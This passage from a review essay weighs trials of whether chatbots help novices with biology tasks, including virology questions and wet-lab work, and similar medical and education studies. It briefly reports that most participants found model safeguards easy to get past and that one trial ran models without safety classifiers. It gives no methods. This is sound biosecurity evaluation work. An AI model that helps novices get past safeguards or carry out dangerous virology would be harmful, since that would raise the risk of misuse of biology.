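This method can be noisy. The software applied its label for LLM refusals to 24.7% of the LLM arm and to 22.1% of the internet arm, who had no LLM. Some of the internet arm may have been speculating about how a chatbot would have replied, since one question invited them to imagine having one. Whatever the reason, the label can't reliably identify who met refusals.

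Zhang and colleagues state that 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting past the models' safeguards. In fact, 10.4% mentioned a difficulty in their written reflections, and the rest didn't bring it up. Refusals probably mattered less here than in the trials by RAND and OpenAI, but a log of refused requests would be stronger evidence of this than what participants left out of their reflections.

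Another problem is that chatbots probably wrote some of the text the software labelled. Responses from the LLM arm were about 38 words longer on average, contained more step-by-step lists and were slightly less clear. Zhang and colleagues conclude that they often included the models' own wording. The software also found more expressions of confidence in these responses, but some of these may have come from the chatbots rather than the participants.

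Deference is associated with better scores, but question difficulty could explain the link. When a question is easy for the models, they tend to give the same answer, so participants accept it and get the question right. The models give different answers to harder questions, which makes participants hesitate, and their final answers are more often wrong whatever they do. Deference and accuracy would then be correlated even if deferring caused none of the improvement. To measure how much accuracy people lose by overruling the model, a trial would have to randomly assign some participants to accept its answer.

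Zhang and colleagues print two randomly chosen notes for each set of problems, and these are sometimes more informative than the labels. On the virology test, a participant found that Claude and Gemini gave conflicting answers about one option, looked for outside sources to settle it, and concluded that nobody should depend on a single model's reply. This person was using the chatbots about as well as a beginner could. On the long coding task, another participant got only general suggestions until they rewrote the prompt to ask for the detail they needed. A third, working on LAB-Bench, thought LLMs had no internet access and may not have known that Deep Research could search it.

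A participant in the pathogen test got past difficult moments by "either relying on the model or just moving on", and never saw a weakness in any of the models. The LLM arm scored 41% on this test, so most of its answers were wrong, and the participant had no way to tell which ones.

### Whether users were the bottleneck

Scale Labs, Scale AI's research group, concludes that a model's capability doesn't determine risk by itself, because how people use the model also plays a significant role. According to the study's abstract, users were not getting the strongest contributions that the LLMs could make. The scores on at least two sets of questions support this, but it is less clear that inexperience with chatbots was the reason.

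The gap appeared even though some participants in both the STEM and non-STEM groups had experience evaluating models or writing prompts. This is evidence against the idea that a little practice closes the gap. But Zhang and colleagues don't give separate scores for the experienced participants, who could have matched the models while the others fell far enough behind to produce the same averages.

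The written questions also require unusually little prompting skill. Participants have the full question on the screen, in an expert's wording, and can paste it into the chatbot. Most asked for direct answers at least once. Poor phrasing could still have lowered their scores, for instance when they asked about parts of a question in their own words. But most of the gap between participants and the model alone probably arose after the first reply, when participants picked one model's answer over another's or replaced it with their own.

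On the molecular biology test, participants scored 25%, while the model working alone scored 49%. If the model they used was also right 49% of the time, and their own answers were right 10% of the time (about the internet arm's score on the pathogen test), they would have had to replace about six in ten of the model's answers, chosen at random, to bring their score down to 25%. That is hard to reconcile with how much this group deferred to the models.

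A more likely explanation is that participants were often using a weaker model than the one in the comparison. The paper says the best single model had the top score on most sets and cites the molecular biology and LAB-Bench results as examples, so these model-alone scores appear to belong to the best model. Researchers identify that model from the results, but participants had to choose one before the results were known, and the best model for one set of questions may not be the best for the next. On Humanity's Last Exam, the best model scored twice as high as the average one. If the typical model got 35% on the molecular biology test, participants would have needed to replace about four answers in ten, which is easier to believe.

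Choosing a model is part of using chatbots well, so participants' inexperience could still help explain why they scored below the best model, but the missing skill may be model choice. Someone who always used a middling model and copied its answers faithfully would fall short of the best model without having prompted badly or trusted the chatbot too little. Picking the highest score after the fact also tends to exaggerate the best model's ability, because the top scorer among several models usually had some luck. The average model may be a fairer comparison, and participants matched it on the pathogen test and beat it on Humanity's Last Exam.

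The multiple-choice format also favours the models, because the options supply the relevant terms and include at least one right answer. People outside a test rarely have such a list. Hong and colleagues, whose laboratory trial of models from the same period found no significant gain in completed work, object that tests like the virology one and LAB-Bench use experts' technical wording, yet many people use the results to predict how useful a model will be to novices. A beginner with a failed experiment has to notice what matters and describe it, so the model-alone score probably overstates what such a person could get from the same model, even with good habits. The study's gap between novices and the model alone may therefore overstate how much of the model's ability novices would waste on a real problem, but it also leaves out the losses that occur before they have formulated a question.

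Participants also often had good reason to doubt the models, especially after seeing several confident mistakes. Even the best model got about half of the molecular biology questions wrong and four-fifths of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam. But doubt improves a score only when the person can find a better answer. The internet arm was right about 5% of the time on the virology test, so a beginner who rejected the model's answer there and looked for another would usually end up with a worse one. An expert knows more about where the model's answer is likely to be wrong.

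That points towards a lack of domain knowledge. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* similarly suggests that people with some university biology may gain more than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the replies. The study can't show how close experts would have come to the models with the same chatbots, because its experts worked without LLMs. The nearest evidence is Anthropic's trial of Mythos Preview, in which biologists came close to the model's own score. That trial used a different task and model in a different year, but a small gap for biologists and a large one for beginners is what one would expect if domain knowledge lets people recognise good answers.

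The beginners seem to have stopped before getting everything they could from the models. On most sets, the LLM arm's scores rose over the session while the internet arm's stayed roughly flat, so continued questioning helped, at least for those who continued. But on the long virology task, where everyone had the paper, the LLM arm's scores fell slightly with time.

Participants may also have misjudged where the chatbots were helping. When asked which kind of assistance was most useful, participants named explanations of concepts in 35% of responses, finding information in 25%, and detecting errors in only 12%. Yet when Zhang and colleagues compared the two arms' written responses, LLM access was associated with a 37-percentage-point increase in the correction of major errors, with a wide confidence interval of 6 to 67, and no significant change in how often people explained their own reasoning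 or did their own research. If the software labeled the responses correctly, chatbots helped more by catching mistakes than by teaching biology. A user who sees the chatbot mainly as a source of explanations may not think to ask it to find mistakes in a finished answer.

Trials of medical advice have found similar gaps between people and the models they use, so biology is unlikely to be the whole cause. By a cautious estimate from the study's figures, beginners in biology lost little or nothing compared with the average model on the two sets where the paper gives that comparison. Compared with the best model, they lost about 30% of the available score on LAB-Bench and about half on the molecular biology test. Nearly all the evidence for those losses comes from ten people, so a few unusual users could have changed the result substantially in either direction.

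## Laboratory trials: what novices did with chatbots at the bench

In a laboratory, a beginner has to work out what to ask a chatbot and then carry out its advice by hand. Hong and colleagues ran the largest public trial of this kind. Its two arms had nearly the same results. The researchers also recorded how often people asked the models for help, which features they used and how their opinion of the models changed over eight weeks.

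### Eight weeks, five tasks

Active Site, a research non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the trial from late June to late August 2025. It recruited 153 people who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques, and randomly assigned 77 to the LLM arm and 76 to the internet arm. Most were undergraduates. Half came from biological subjects, so many of the novices knew some biology despite having little laboratory experience.

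Participants worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks, all with low-risk materials: measuring tiny volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. The main outcome was the share of people who completed all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Participants could try each task as often as they liked. They had to pick their materials from a stock list that included things they didn't need.

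Before randomisation, all participants took a four-hour introduction to LLMs. They practised writing prompts, giving a model images and documents, and dealing with invented answers, using examples close to biology but unrelated to the tasks. Both arms had the same training, so the trial can't show whether it helped. The course was also very short compared with the 156 hours participants could then spend in the laboratory.

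People in the LLM arm could use any model from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, and could ask several the same question. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, so refusals probably mattered much less than in RAND's trial. GPT-5 became available about two weeks before the trial ended and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before, so anyone who wanted to use the newest models had little time to get used to them.

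The rules barred participants from using the models outside the sessions or studying the techniques at home. This kept the arms comparable, though someone with a real project would presumably keep asking the chatbot between sessions. In a survey about whether they had followed the rules, four people in the internet arm admitted using an AI tool once or occasionally, and seven gave no answer. Excluding those four changed none of the conclusions.

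### A weak result and an insensitive trial

Four people in the LLM arm completed all three core tasks, compared with five in the internet arm. But the LLM arm did better on four of the five individual tasks.

| Task | LLM arm | Internet arm | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring tiny volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% | +4.2 |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% | +13.6 |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% | −2.8 |
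| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% | +6.3 |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | +3.8 |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | −1.4 |

None of these differences was statistically significant among everyone randomised. The difference in growing cells came closest (P = 0.059), and it was significant among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, where the LLM arm's success rate was 80% against 63%. The LLM arm also succeeded at this task about six days sooner on average and needed fewer attempts.

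Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together, allowing for differences in task difficulty and participants' ability. They estimate that LLM access multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4. The 95% interval runs from 0.74, a modest loss, to 2.62, and they put the probability of a gain at 86%. They added this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the outcome they had registered in advance.

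The trial was also less sensitive than its designers had intended, because fewer participants completed the core tasks than the 18.8% of the internet arm and 40.4% of the LLM arm they had assumed. It had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have meant roughly 12% of the LLM arm finishing instead of 7%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The main result is therefore strong evidence against the very large effect the designers had planned for, but the trial could easily have missed a smaller, useful effect.

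Outside forecasters had also been too optimistic. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict the results before anyone knew them. Some were virologists or biosecurity experts and others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet arm and 27% of the LLM arm would succeed. Virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, at 30% and 40%. Even for people without a chatbot, the forecasters expected nearly twice as many successes as occurred, so part of their error came from underestimating how hard laboratory work is for beginners, not from how people used the models.

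### What people asked, showed and watched

On average, people in the LLM arm sent 23 prompts a day, or about one every ten minutes of a four-hour session, so most used the models repeatedly. But individual use over the trial ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens, the fragments of words that LLMs read and write. The highest total averages about 36,000 tokens a session, most of which must have been the models' replies, since nobody types that much in four hours of laboratory work. Some of the lowest totals probably came from people who left early, as 13 of the 77 missed the attendance threshold.

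Hong and colleagues report that 40% of the LLM arm never uploaded an image, the clearest sign in the trial that people didn't use a helpful feature. A novice who can't name what has gone wrong in a dish can photograph it, and the introductory course had covered image tools. But the count includes only OpenAI's and Google's models, because the researchers couldn't export uploaded files from Claude. Claude accounted for about a quarter of all tokens, so some of the 40% may have uploaded images there.

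Both arms rated YouTube more helpful than any single LLM. The comparison slightly favors YouTube, because participants in the LLM arm split their use among three companies' models. Still, participants with the best models of the time kept watching videos. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstrations teach manual technique, such as keeping a sample free of contamination, better than text does. If so, there was a limit to what better prompting could have achieved, because a written reply cannot demonstrate a technique.

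Between week 2 and week 8, people in the LLM arm became less convinced that the models were helping them, while people in the internet arm became more convinced that a model would have helped. Average frustration fell in both arms, so general discouragement doesn't explain this. The LLM arm hadn't started out hostile to LLMs either, as its members rated them an average of 3.8 out of 5 for usefulness and ease of use in an early survey.

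The chatbot arm's falling confidence may reflect under-reliance, as some participants may have stopped asking questions that the models could have answered. It may also reflect reasonable caution after eight weeks of seeing wrong answers. Their lower opinion was closer to the trial's result than that of participants in the internet arm, who became more confident in chatbots without using them. To distinguish under-reliance from reasonable caution, researchers would have to check whether the advice that participants ignored was right.

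The models' usefulness depended heavily on the task. The LLM arm gained most in growing cells, where the models gave participants usable step-by-step instructions. Assembling DNA required the right sequences and the right items from the stock list, and the models often got these wrong. The LLM arm asked for materials sooner but was no more likely to ask for the correct ones.

The contrast is surprising because 55% of the internet arm managed to grow cells, a task beginners weren't supposed to be able to learn from a screen. It depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy, which people usually learn from a mentor. DNA assembly involves handwork too, but much of the difficulty is in making the right choices, and a chatbot ought to be able to help with those. A more practised user might have caught some of the models' errors by comparing two models' answers. Without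 a score for the models working alone on these choices, nobody can say how many errors a better question would have prevented.

Participants in the LLM arm don't seem to have given up more readily than those in the internet arm. Hong and colleagues divided the four later tasks into 22 steps, and more people in the LLM arm than in the internet arm reached all but the last step of DNA assembly. (Active Site's own summary gives 16 steps out of 17.) The 21 steps are not independent evidence, because anyone who gets far in a task also counts at every earlier step. But if participants had often dropped workable approaches because a chatbot had confused them, the LLM arm would probably have fallen behind partway through the tasks, and it didn't.

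### Testing whether chatbot skill mattered

Hong and colleagues also tested whether participants with earlier LLM experience gained more from the models, a question OpenAI's analysis had left open. They could test this only for growing cells, because too few participants succeeded at the later tasks.

| Characteristic | Change in the LLM benefit | 95% interval | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier LLM experience (self-reported) | 0.57 | 0.28 to 1.16 | 0.12 |
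| Earlier biology experience | 0.68 | 0.34 to 1.36 | 0.27 |
| Non-verbal reasoning | 0.94 | 0.39 to 2.27 | 0.90 |
| YouTube searches during the trial | 0.66 | 0.27 to 1.65 | 0.38 |

Each figure in the second column is a ratio of two odds ratios. In the internet arm, people one standard deviation above average in earlier LLM experience had 1.35 times the odds of growing cells successfully as people with average experience. In the LLM arm, the corresponding odds ratio was 0.78. Dividing 0.78 by 1.35 gives about 0.57. If practice with chatbots helped people get more from the models, the ratio would be above 1.

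In the point estimate, people with less chatbot experience gained more, but the difference isn't significant. The interval ends at 1.16, which leaves room for only a small advantage from chatbot experience on this task. This is stronger evidence against blaming inexperience with chatbots than anything in OpenAI's trial.

It has weaknesses too. Participants rated their own experience, and the four-hour course may have reduced the differences between them. More importantly, growing cells is probably the task where chatbot skill matters least, because the models gave usable instructions to people who simply asked for them. Skill should matter more in DNA assembly, where users had to spot wrong details, but only 12 people in the LLM arm and 14 in the internet arm completed it.

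Non-verbal reasoning did predict success. People who scored one standard deviation higher on a test of it had about 1.9 times the odds of growing cells successfully, and the advantage was almost the same with or without a chatbot. Similar general ability may also explain the high score of RAND's LLM-experienced team.

Hong and colleagues also checked whether people who used the models more did better. They found no significant link between growing cells successfully and either tokens per session or the number of images uploaded. The odds ratio for images was 0.95, very close to 1, which would mean no relationship. For tokens it was 1.39, with an interval from 0.71 to 2.73, so heavy users could have been either more or less likely to succeed.

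Heavy use is a poor measure of skill because people who are struggling ask more questions. Suppose half of the users run into few problems, send 10 prompts a day and succeed 80% of the time, compared with 75% without a chatbot. The other half run into many problems, send 36 prompts a day and succeed 60% of the time, compared with 45% without one. The average is 23 prompts a day, as in the trial. The chatbot raises the heavy users' success rate by 15 percentage points and the light users' by only 5, but the heavy users still succeed less often, so a researcher who compared prompts with success would wrongly conclude that asking more questions does harm.

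Token counts also measure length more than quality. A vague question often gets a long, general reply, while someone who describes the problem exactly may need only one short exchange. And the token figure covers sessions on all the tasks, but the test of success covers only growing cells.

### Too little biology, or too little practice with prompts

The data only loosely support either of Hong and colleagues' explanations, that participants knew too little biology or that they had too little skill with prompts.

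The wrong requests for materials are consistent with a lack of biology knowledge. A trained biologist would probably have noticed that some of the suggested items didn't belong together, but a beginner had little to check them against. The moderator test found no sign that people with more biology experience gained more from the models. However, 84% of participants scored 10 or less on a 30-point scale of earlier experience, so the trial had almost no highly experienced participants and was unlikely to detect such a difference.

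The researchers cite three findings as evidence that participants lacked prompting skill. 40% uploaded no images, use varied widely, and use was not linked to success. They take the last finding as a sign that using LLMs well may require more expertise than participants had or picked up in the course. That is possible, but use would also be unrelated to success if the model had little to offer on the task.

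In a post for METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, Luca Righetti, who co-wrote the trial paper, leans towards explaining the result by how participants used the models. He argues that trials like this one measure a combination of what a model can do at its best and how well people can use it, and that many participants may be slow to learn. His example is the lack of image uploads, though he adds that it would take more data to know whether images help. He also thinks the trial still suggests that the risk from AI in biology was lower than most experts had believed from test scores. The problems he lists for future trials include how to teach novices to get the most from new models and how to search hundreds of pages of conversation for wrong advice. Researchers need to do that search before they can say how often the models failed and how often the users did.

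The length of the trial is some evidence against the idea that participants only needed practice. By the end, the average participant in the LLM arm had probably sent more than 800 prompts, far more than OpenAI's participants could have sent in five hours. If unfamiliarity with chatbots had been the main obstacle and had worn off with use, participants should have found the models more helpful as the weeks passed, but they found them less helpful. They may have kept repeating the same poor habits, though, because nobody showed them what better questions would have produced.

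### What observers saw in smaller studies

Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024), a US government research centre, announced a study with OpenAI in which experts would carry out laboratory tasks with GPT-4o, a model that handles images and voice as well as text. The published pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, instead recruited ten employees with no laboratory experience. All had the internet, and half also had OpenAI's o1 model. They had about three days to get bacteria to produce a protein.

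Three of the five people with o1 finished on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, four people with o1 and three without it had finished, and a laboratory test confirmed the protein for three people with o1 and two without it. The researchers acknowledge that differences of one or two people show very little about uplift.

In an early version of the study, the researchers gave volunteers a form of ChatGPT with video and voice because they expected untrained people to prefer being shown and told. Most found it distracting. Some disliked the voice or the model's frequent questions, others had trouble pointing the camera at their work, and volunteers generally ended up relying on written instructions. The model also caused a lot of confusion by repeatedly telling people to press a red button on equipment that had none. Using o1 with its research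 mode seemed to solve that problem, but its answers were so long that people lost time sifting through them.

These observations suggest another explanation for the missing images in the Active Site trial. Some participants may have tried the feature at home, or heard about it, and decided that it wasn't worth the trouble. The Los Alamos volunteers had a feature that ought to have suited beginners, but they gave it up because it worked badly. In usage data alone, that would look like inexperience. The comparison isn't exact, because live video is clumsier than a single photograph.

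When Los Alamos participants got stuck, an expert offered help, for instance with writing another prompt, without telling them the next step. Because staff supplied some of the missing skill, the pilot can't measure how much poor prompting holds people back. The help does suggest that staff thought a better prompt would be enough for some participants to continue. The researchers caution that, because of this help, the internet group's fairly high success rate shouldn't be taken as what such people could do alone.

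The UK AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, has reported results that are more encouraging for novices but more worrying for security. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of tests. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, the institute found that non-experts using models were almost five times as likely to write a workable protocol for a demanding virology procedure as people with only the internet. The institute's internal studies also found that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with an LLM, and that models were significantly more helpful than PhD-level experts in troubleshooting experiments.

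The fivefold figure is for writing a protocol, not carrying one out. Novices succeeding with an LLM doesn't show that the LLM helped, since more than half of Active Site's internet arm succeeded at growing cells without one. The troubleshooting result is more relevant to participants' skill with chatbots, because a person has to describe a failed experiment well enough for the model to find the fault. If the novices in these studies managed that, poor questions can't be an obstacle everywhere. However, Hong and colleagues class the institute's hands-on work among studies that are small, short or both.

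### No repeat with newer models

No one appears to have published a repeat of the Active Site trial with 2026 models. Active Site says it is committed to repeating the work, partly because users will become more familiar with AI tools. Writing for METR, Righetti notes that four new frontier models came out during the trial, and he would like large trials about every six months. The trial cost $1.9 million, but he thinks a shortage of people who can run such studies is a bigger obstacle than money.

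After learning the 2025 results, the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues expected little change, predicting that 7% of an LLM arm would complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. They had been far too optimistic the first time and may have overcorrected. In September 2026, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* still described the evidence on laboratory uplift as mixed and suggested that uplift may depend on users' expertise. Even if a repeat produced a much better result, the cause would be unclear, because both the models and the users would have changed since 2025.

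### Why the laboratory and the computer disagree

Zhang and colleagues, using models from the same period, reported an odds ratio of 4.16 in favour of novices with LLMs, which corresponds to about 3.4 times the accuracy (a little over 17% against about 5%). The comparable Active Site figure is 1.4, with an upper limit of 2.62, so imprecision doesn't fully explain the difference. But part of the difference comes from expressing both results as ratios. More than half of the internet arm grew cells successfully, so the ratio for that task could not have exceeded 1.8 even if everyone in the LLM arm had succeeded. The gain on that task was 13.6 percentage points, slightly more than the 12 points in Zhang and colleagues' computer-based study. The average gain over all five laboratory tasks was about 5 points, which is smaller but not negligible.

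The internet was also more useful for the laboratory tasks than for the virology questions. People without a chatbot answered those questions correctly about 5% of the time, so a model that could answer them had room to raise scores by almost the full amount. The laboratory tasks used standard techniques, and people could learn much of what they needed from written guides and videos. A chatbot that repeated good published advice would have raised scores on the questions but helped much less in the laboratory.

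*From Protocol to Pipette* interprets the two studies as a sign that the intellectual barriers to dangerous biology are falling faster than the physical ones. Handwork accounts for some of the disagreement between the studies, but the laboratory results don't fit this explanation neatly. The LLM arm gained most in growing cells, which takes a lot of handwork, and gained nothing in completing DNA assembly, where much of the difficulty was choosing the right materials.

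A better explanation for that failure may be that one wrong step can ruin a laboratory plan. A model can earn partial credit on a test, but if a plan depends on five choices and the model gets each one right 80% of the time, the whole plan is right only about a third of the time, assuming the errors are independent. When a plan fails, the user finds out days later, often without knowing which choice was wrong, and then has to describe the failure well enough to get useful help.

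At that point the user's skill should matter more in a laboratory than at a computer, and domain knowledge probably matters more than familiarity with chatbots, because users have to know which details to report. The Active Site data neither confirm nor contradict this, because the researchers could test for moderators only on the task where the models' general instructions were good enough, and nearly all of their participants were beginners at the bench.

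*From Protocol to Pipette* proposes studying a different arrangement, in which a novice plans the work with a chatbot and trained staff or an automated laboratory carry it out. The novice's poor bench skills would then no longer affect the result. But the models would still get specifics wrong and the novice would still have difficulty spotting the errors, the two problems that caused the poor results in DNA assembly.

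## Experiments outside biology on training people to use chatbots

No biology trial has randomly assigned some participants to training in chatbot use and left the others untrained. Active Site, for instance, gave everyone its four-hour introduction. Researchers in medicine, education and software have come closer to this comparison, though some of the studies that recommend training never compared trained people with untrained ones. Together, the studies give a better idea of how far people's answers fall short of what the model can do, and how much teaching, practice or a different way of working narrows that gap.

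### Patients and doctors who trailed the model

Members of the public who asked chatbots for medical advice fell further short of the models' own performance than the beginners in Zhang and colleagues' biology study did. Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford gave 1,298 people written medical scenarios and asked them to identify a condition that might be responsible and decide what kind of care to seek. Some used one of three LLMs, and a control group used any source they liked. The models alone named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35%, no more often than the control group. They often didn't tell the model about important symptoms, and often left its correct suggestions out of their final answers.

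These volunteers, like biology novices with a failed experiment, had to decide which details to report and then judge a reply on a subject they didn't know. The study can't separate the effect of familiarity with chatbots from that of medical knowledge, because using chatbots every day doesn't usually give people medical training.

Doctors using GPT-4 also scored lower than GPT-4 alone, despite their domain knowledge. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 US physicians an hour to work through up to six cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4 in addition to their usual resources. Graders who didn't know which group a doctor was in scored the three likeliest diagnoses, the findings for and against each, and the next steps. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, an adjusted difference of 2 percentage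 points with a confidence interval from −4 to 8. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

Goh and colleagues suggest that prompts may explain the gap. They had refined the prompt for the model-alone runs over several rounds, while the doctors had no training in writing prompts. This explanation is reasonable, but the trial doesn't test it. The published analysis uses the transcripts only to show that all 22 doctors whose transcripts survived used the chatbot. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, lists other possible explanations, including doctors sticking to their first idea or dismissing correct suggestions, and notes that all of them are still hypotheses.

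The scoring may also have favoured the model. The rubric gave points for each finding that a doctor wrote down for or against a diagnosis, and doctors with GPT-4 spent a median of under nine minutes on a case. A model writes a long answer in every box. Some of the model's lead may therefore reflect how much the doctors chose to write down. OpenAI suspected something similar about the completeness scores in its biology trial.

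Goh and colleagues also compared doctors by how often they had used LLMs before. Those who used them more than once a month scored 5 points higher with GPT-4 than similar doctors without it (interval −7 to 16). Less frequent users scored half a point lower with it (−8 to 7). This is what we would expect if practice helped, but only nine of the 25 doctors with GPT-4 were frequent users. The 5.5-point difference between the groups is uncertain by about 14 points either way, by a rough calculation from the two intervals. The corresponding estimate in the Active Site trial was in the opposite direction and was also compatible with no effect.

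A companion experiment makes inexperience look less important. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* describes a trial, begun the same winter and also using GPT-4, in which 92 physicians answered open-ended questions about how to treat patients. Doctors who had the model scored 6.5 points higher (interval 2.7 to 10.2) and took about two minutes longer per case. If unfamiliarity with chatbots had been the main thing holding doctors back in the diagnostic trial, it should have held them back here too. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a review that compares the two trials, cautions that the difference in results could come from the tasks, the scoring or the way doctors interacted with the model. In the diagnostic trial, doctors with GPT-4 spent, if anything, slightly less time on each case than the others, and perhaps they stopped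 asking too soon.

### Twenty hours of training, or a redesigned tool

*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a trial of doctors trained to use LLMs, run in Pakistan between December 2024 and May 2025. Its design closely follows that of Goh and colleagues. The 58 doctors who completed the Pakistani trial had 75 minutes for up to six cases. Those with an LLM averaged 71.4% and those with conventional resources averaged 42.6%, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it.

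All the doctors had taken a course beforehand. The trial's registration, *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar, 2025), specified at least ten hours on using ChatGPT-4o, writing prompts and evaluating the output. LUMS, the university in Lahore whose researchers led the study, says the course lasted 20 hours and included lessons on recognising when the AI is wrong. In 31% of cases the doctors did better than the model, which had apparently missed warning signs and details of the patient's circumstances, so at least some of them were doing more than copying its answers.

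The trial can't support the abstract's conclusion that the results underscore the need for AI education, because the doctors without the LLM had taken the same course. The 27.5-point difference is the effect of giving trained doctors an LLM. The trial had no group of untrained doctors with the same LLM, so it couldn't measure the effect of training.

One can compare the Pakistani doctors with the untrained American ones, though only loosely. A useful measure is the share of the gap that doctors closed, meaning the gap between their score without the model and the model's own score:

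$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{score with the model} - \text{score without it}}{\text{model-alone score} - \text{score without it}}.$$

A doctor who copied the model's answer every time would close the whole gap, and one who accepted it in a random 70% of cases and otherwise used their own would close about 70%.

In a third trial, *From Tool to Teammate*, researchers took the opposite approach and changed the tool. Responding to Goh and colleagues' disappointing result, they built a version of GPT-4 with standing instructions for working through a case together with a clinician. They tested it with 70 clinicians, giving the model's opinion either before or after the clinician's own. Clinicians scored 85% and 82% in these two arrangements, against 75% with their usual resources, while the model alone scored 90%.

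| Trial | Without the model | With the model | Model alone | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, ordinary chatbot, no training | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
| Pakistan, 20 hours of training | 43% | 71% | 83% | 71% |
| Redesigned tool, model's opinion first | 75% | 85% | 90% | 67% |
| Redesigned tool, model's opinion second | 75% | 82% | 90% | 47% |

The Pakistani doctors closed far more of the gap than the untrained Americans, which is the best argument in the medical literature for teaching people to use chatbots. But they also started from a much lower score, and doctors who can see that their own answer is shaky have more reason to accept the model's, even without training. They also used GPT-4o, a later model than the Americans had. The clinicians with the redesigned tool started from almost the same score as the Americans and still closed between half and two thirds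 of the gap. That suggests that much of the loss in the American trial came from giving busy doctors an empty text box, and that better design can remove a good part of that loss without turning users into experts.

A smaller study removed the prompting altogether. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, 28 doctors, from recent trainees to consultants in blood diseases, diagnosed five cases on their own and then tried again after seeing diagnoses that an LLM had already produced. Scores rose on the second attempt, and although less experienced doctors had scored lower than the specialists on the first, the differences were no longer significant. With seven doctors in each group, the study could easily have missed a real difference, and part of the rise may have come from looking at the same cases twice. Still, the result is consistent with the view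 that people with less domain knowledge can use a good answer once they are shown it.

These results may not apply to biology novices. The junior doctors had years of medical training and could recognise a plausible diagnosis. Active Site's participants also had answers in front of them, but in DNA assembly they often couldn't tell which details were wrong. A tool that shows its answers prominently would help where the answers are right. The Pakistani course taught prompting and checking, but its students already knew medicine, and there is little reason to think that 20 hours of such training would let a beginner notice a wrong DNA sequence.

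There is also little evidence on whether the effects of training last. The Pakistani doctors took only one test. *Effectiveness of Informed AI Use on Clinical Competence of General Practitioners*, a larger international study, found that doctors scored higher on clinical scenarios after a tailored AI course than before. However, the study had no untrained group, and the doctors who finished both tests were probably the ones most interested in AI.

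### Short lessons in prompting

Most people who use chatbots will never get 20 hours of instruction, but shorter lessons also change how people write prompts. *Understanding Learner-LLM Chatbot Interactions and the Impact of Prompting Guidelines* (2025) compared learners' average performance in the three sessions before training with their average in the three sessions after it. After training, their prompts followed the task better and their conversations with the model improved. The training accounted for roughly 8 or 9% of the variation in scores.

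Each learner had received one of three sets of prompting guidelines, and which set they received made no detectable difference. If the content of the advice hardly mattered, the learners may have improved because they had practised, or because any advice made them take more care. Either explanation would mean that poor prompting is fairly easy to fix, which fits poorly with the fall in the Active Site participants' opinion of the models over eight weeks.

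Experiments in teaching measure a different outcome, learning, and their results are mixed. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a review, describes one in which 95 undergraduates studied construction engineering with either an AI assistant or lecture slides only. On a later test, students who used the assistant with a structured framework for prompting scored 0.86 standard deviations higher than the slides-only group, while those who used it without the framework scored only 0.09 higher. But when Franco and colleagues had 572 students at the University of Nottingham learn some Esperanto, those given brief written guidance on using ChatGPT to learn did no better than those with unrestricted access or no access. A framework that students must follow may well help more than a page of advice they can skim, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways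 to be sure.

In both cases the students took the final test without the AI. An uplift trial measures how well people do while they have the model, and the two results can differ greatly. In a programming study from the same review, learners with AI did better during training by 1.67 standard deviations, but no better than the others on a test without it. Performance with the tool matters more for security, since an attacker would still have the chatbot. The unassisted test also matters for the question of habits, because people who learn little biology while a chatbot does the work may be no better at spotting errors at the end than at the beginning.

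In a randomised experiment, Cruces, Fernandez Meijide and colleagues (2026, *Does Generative AI Narrow Education-Based Productivity Gaps?*) found the same split. People who used an AI assistant intensively did well on the task however much effort they put in themselves, but they did substantially better on a follow-up only if they had also made a sustained effort of their own. On tasks the model can handle, then, a user may need little skill beyond the willingness to keep asking. In the Active Site trial, growing cells was closer to this kind of task than DNA assembly was.

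Apart from how they phrase prompts, inexperienced users may not know what a chatbot is good for. *Mapping AI into Production*, a working paper, reports an experiment with 515 fast-growing startups, some of which received information about how other firms had reorganised their work around AI. The startups that received this information found 44% more uses for AI than the rest. The experiment studied companies rather than individuals, and finding a use for AI doesn't mean profiting from it. Still, the size of the effect is notable because the treatment was only information, and one would expect fast-growing startups to adopt AI quickly anyway. A novice who never thinks to photograph a failed experiment, or to ask the chatbot to find mistakes in a finished plan, might be in a similar position. But information isn't always enough. Active Site's course covered image tools, and many participants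 apparently never used them.

### Programmers with months of practice

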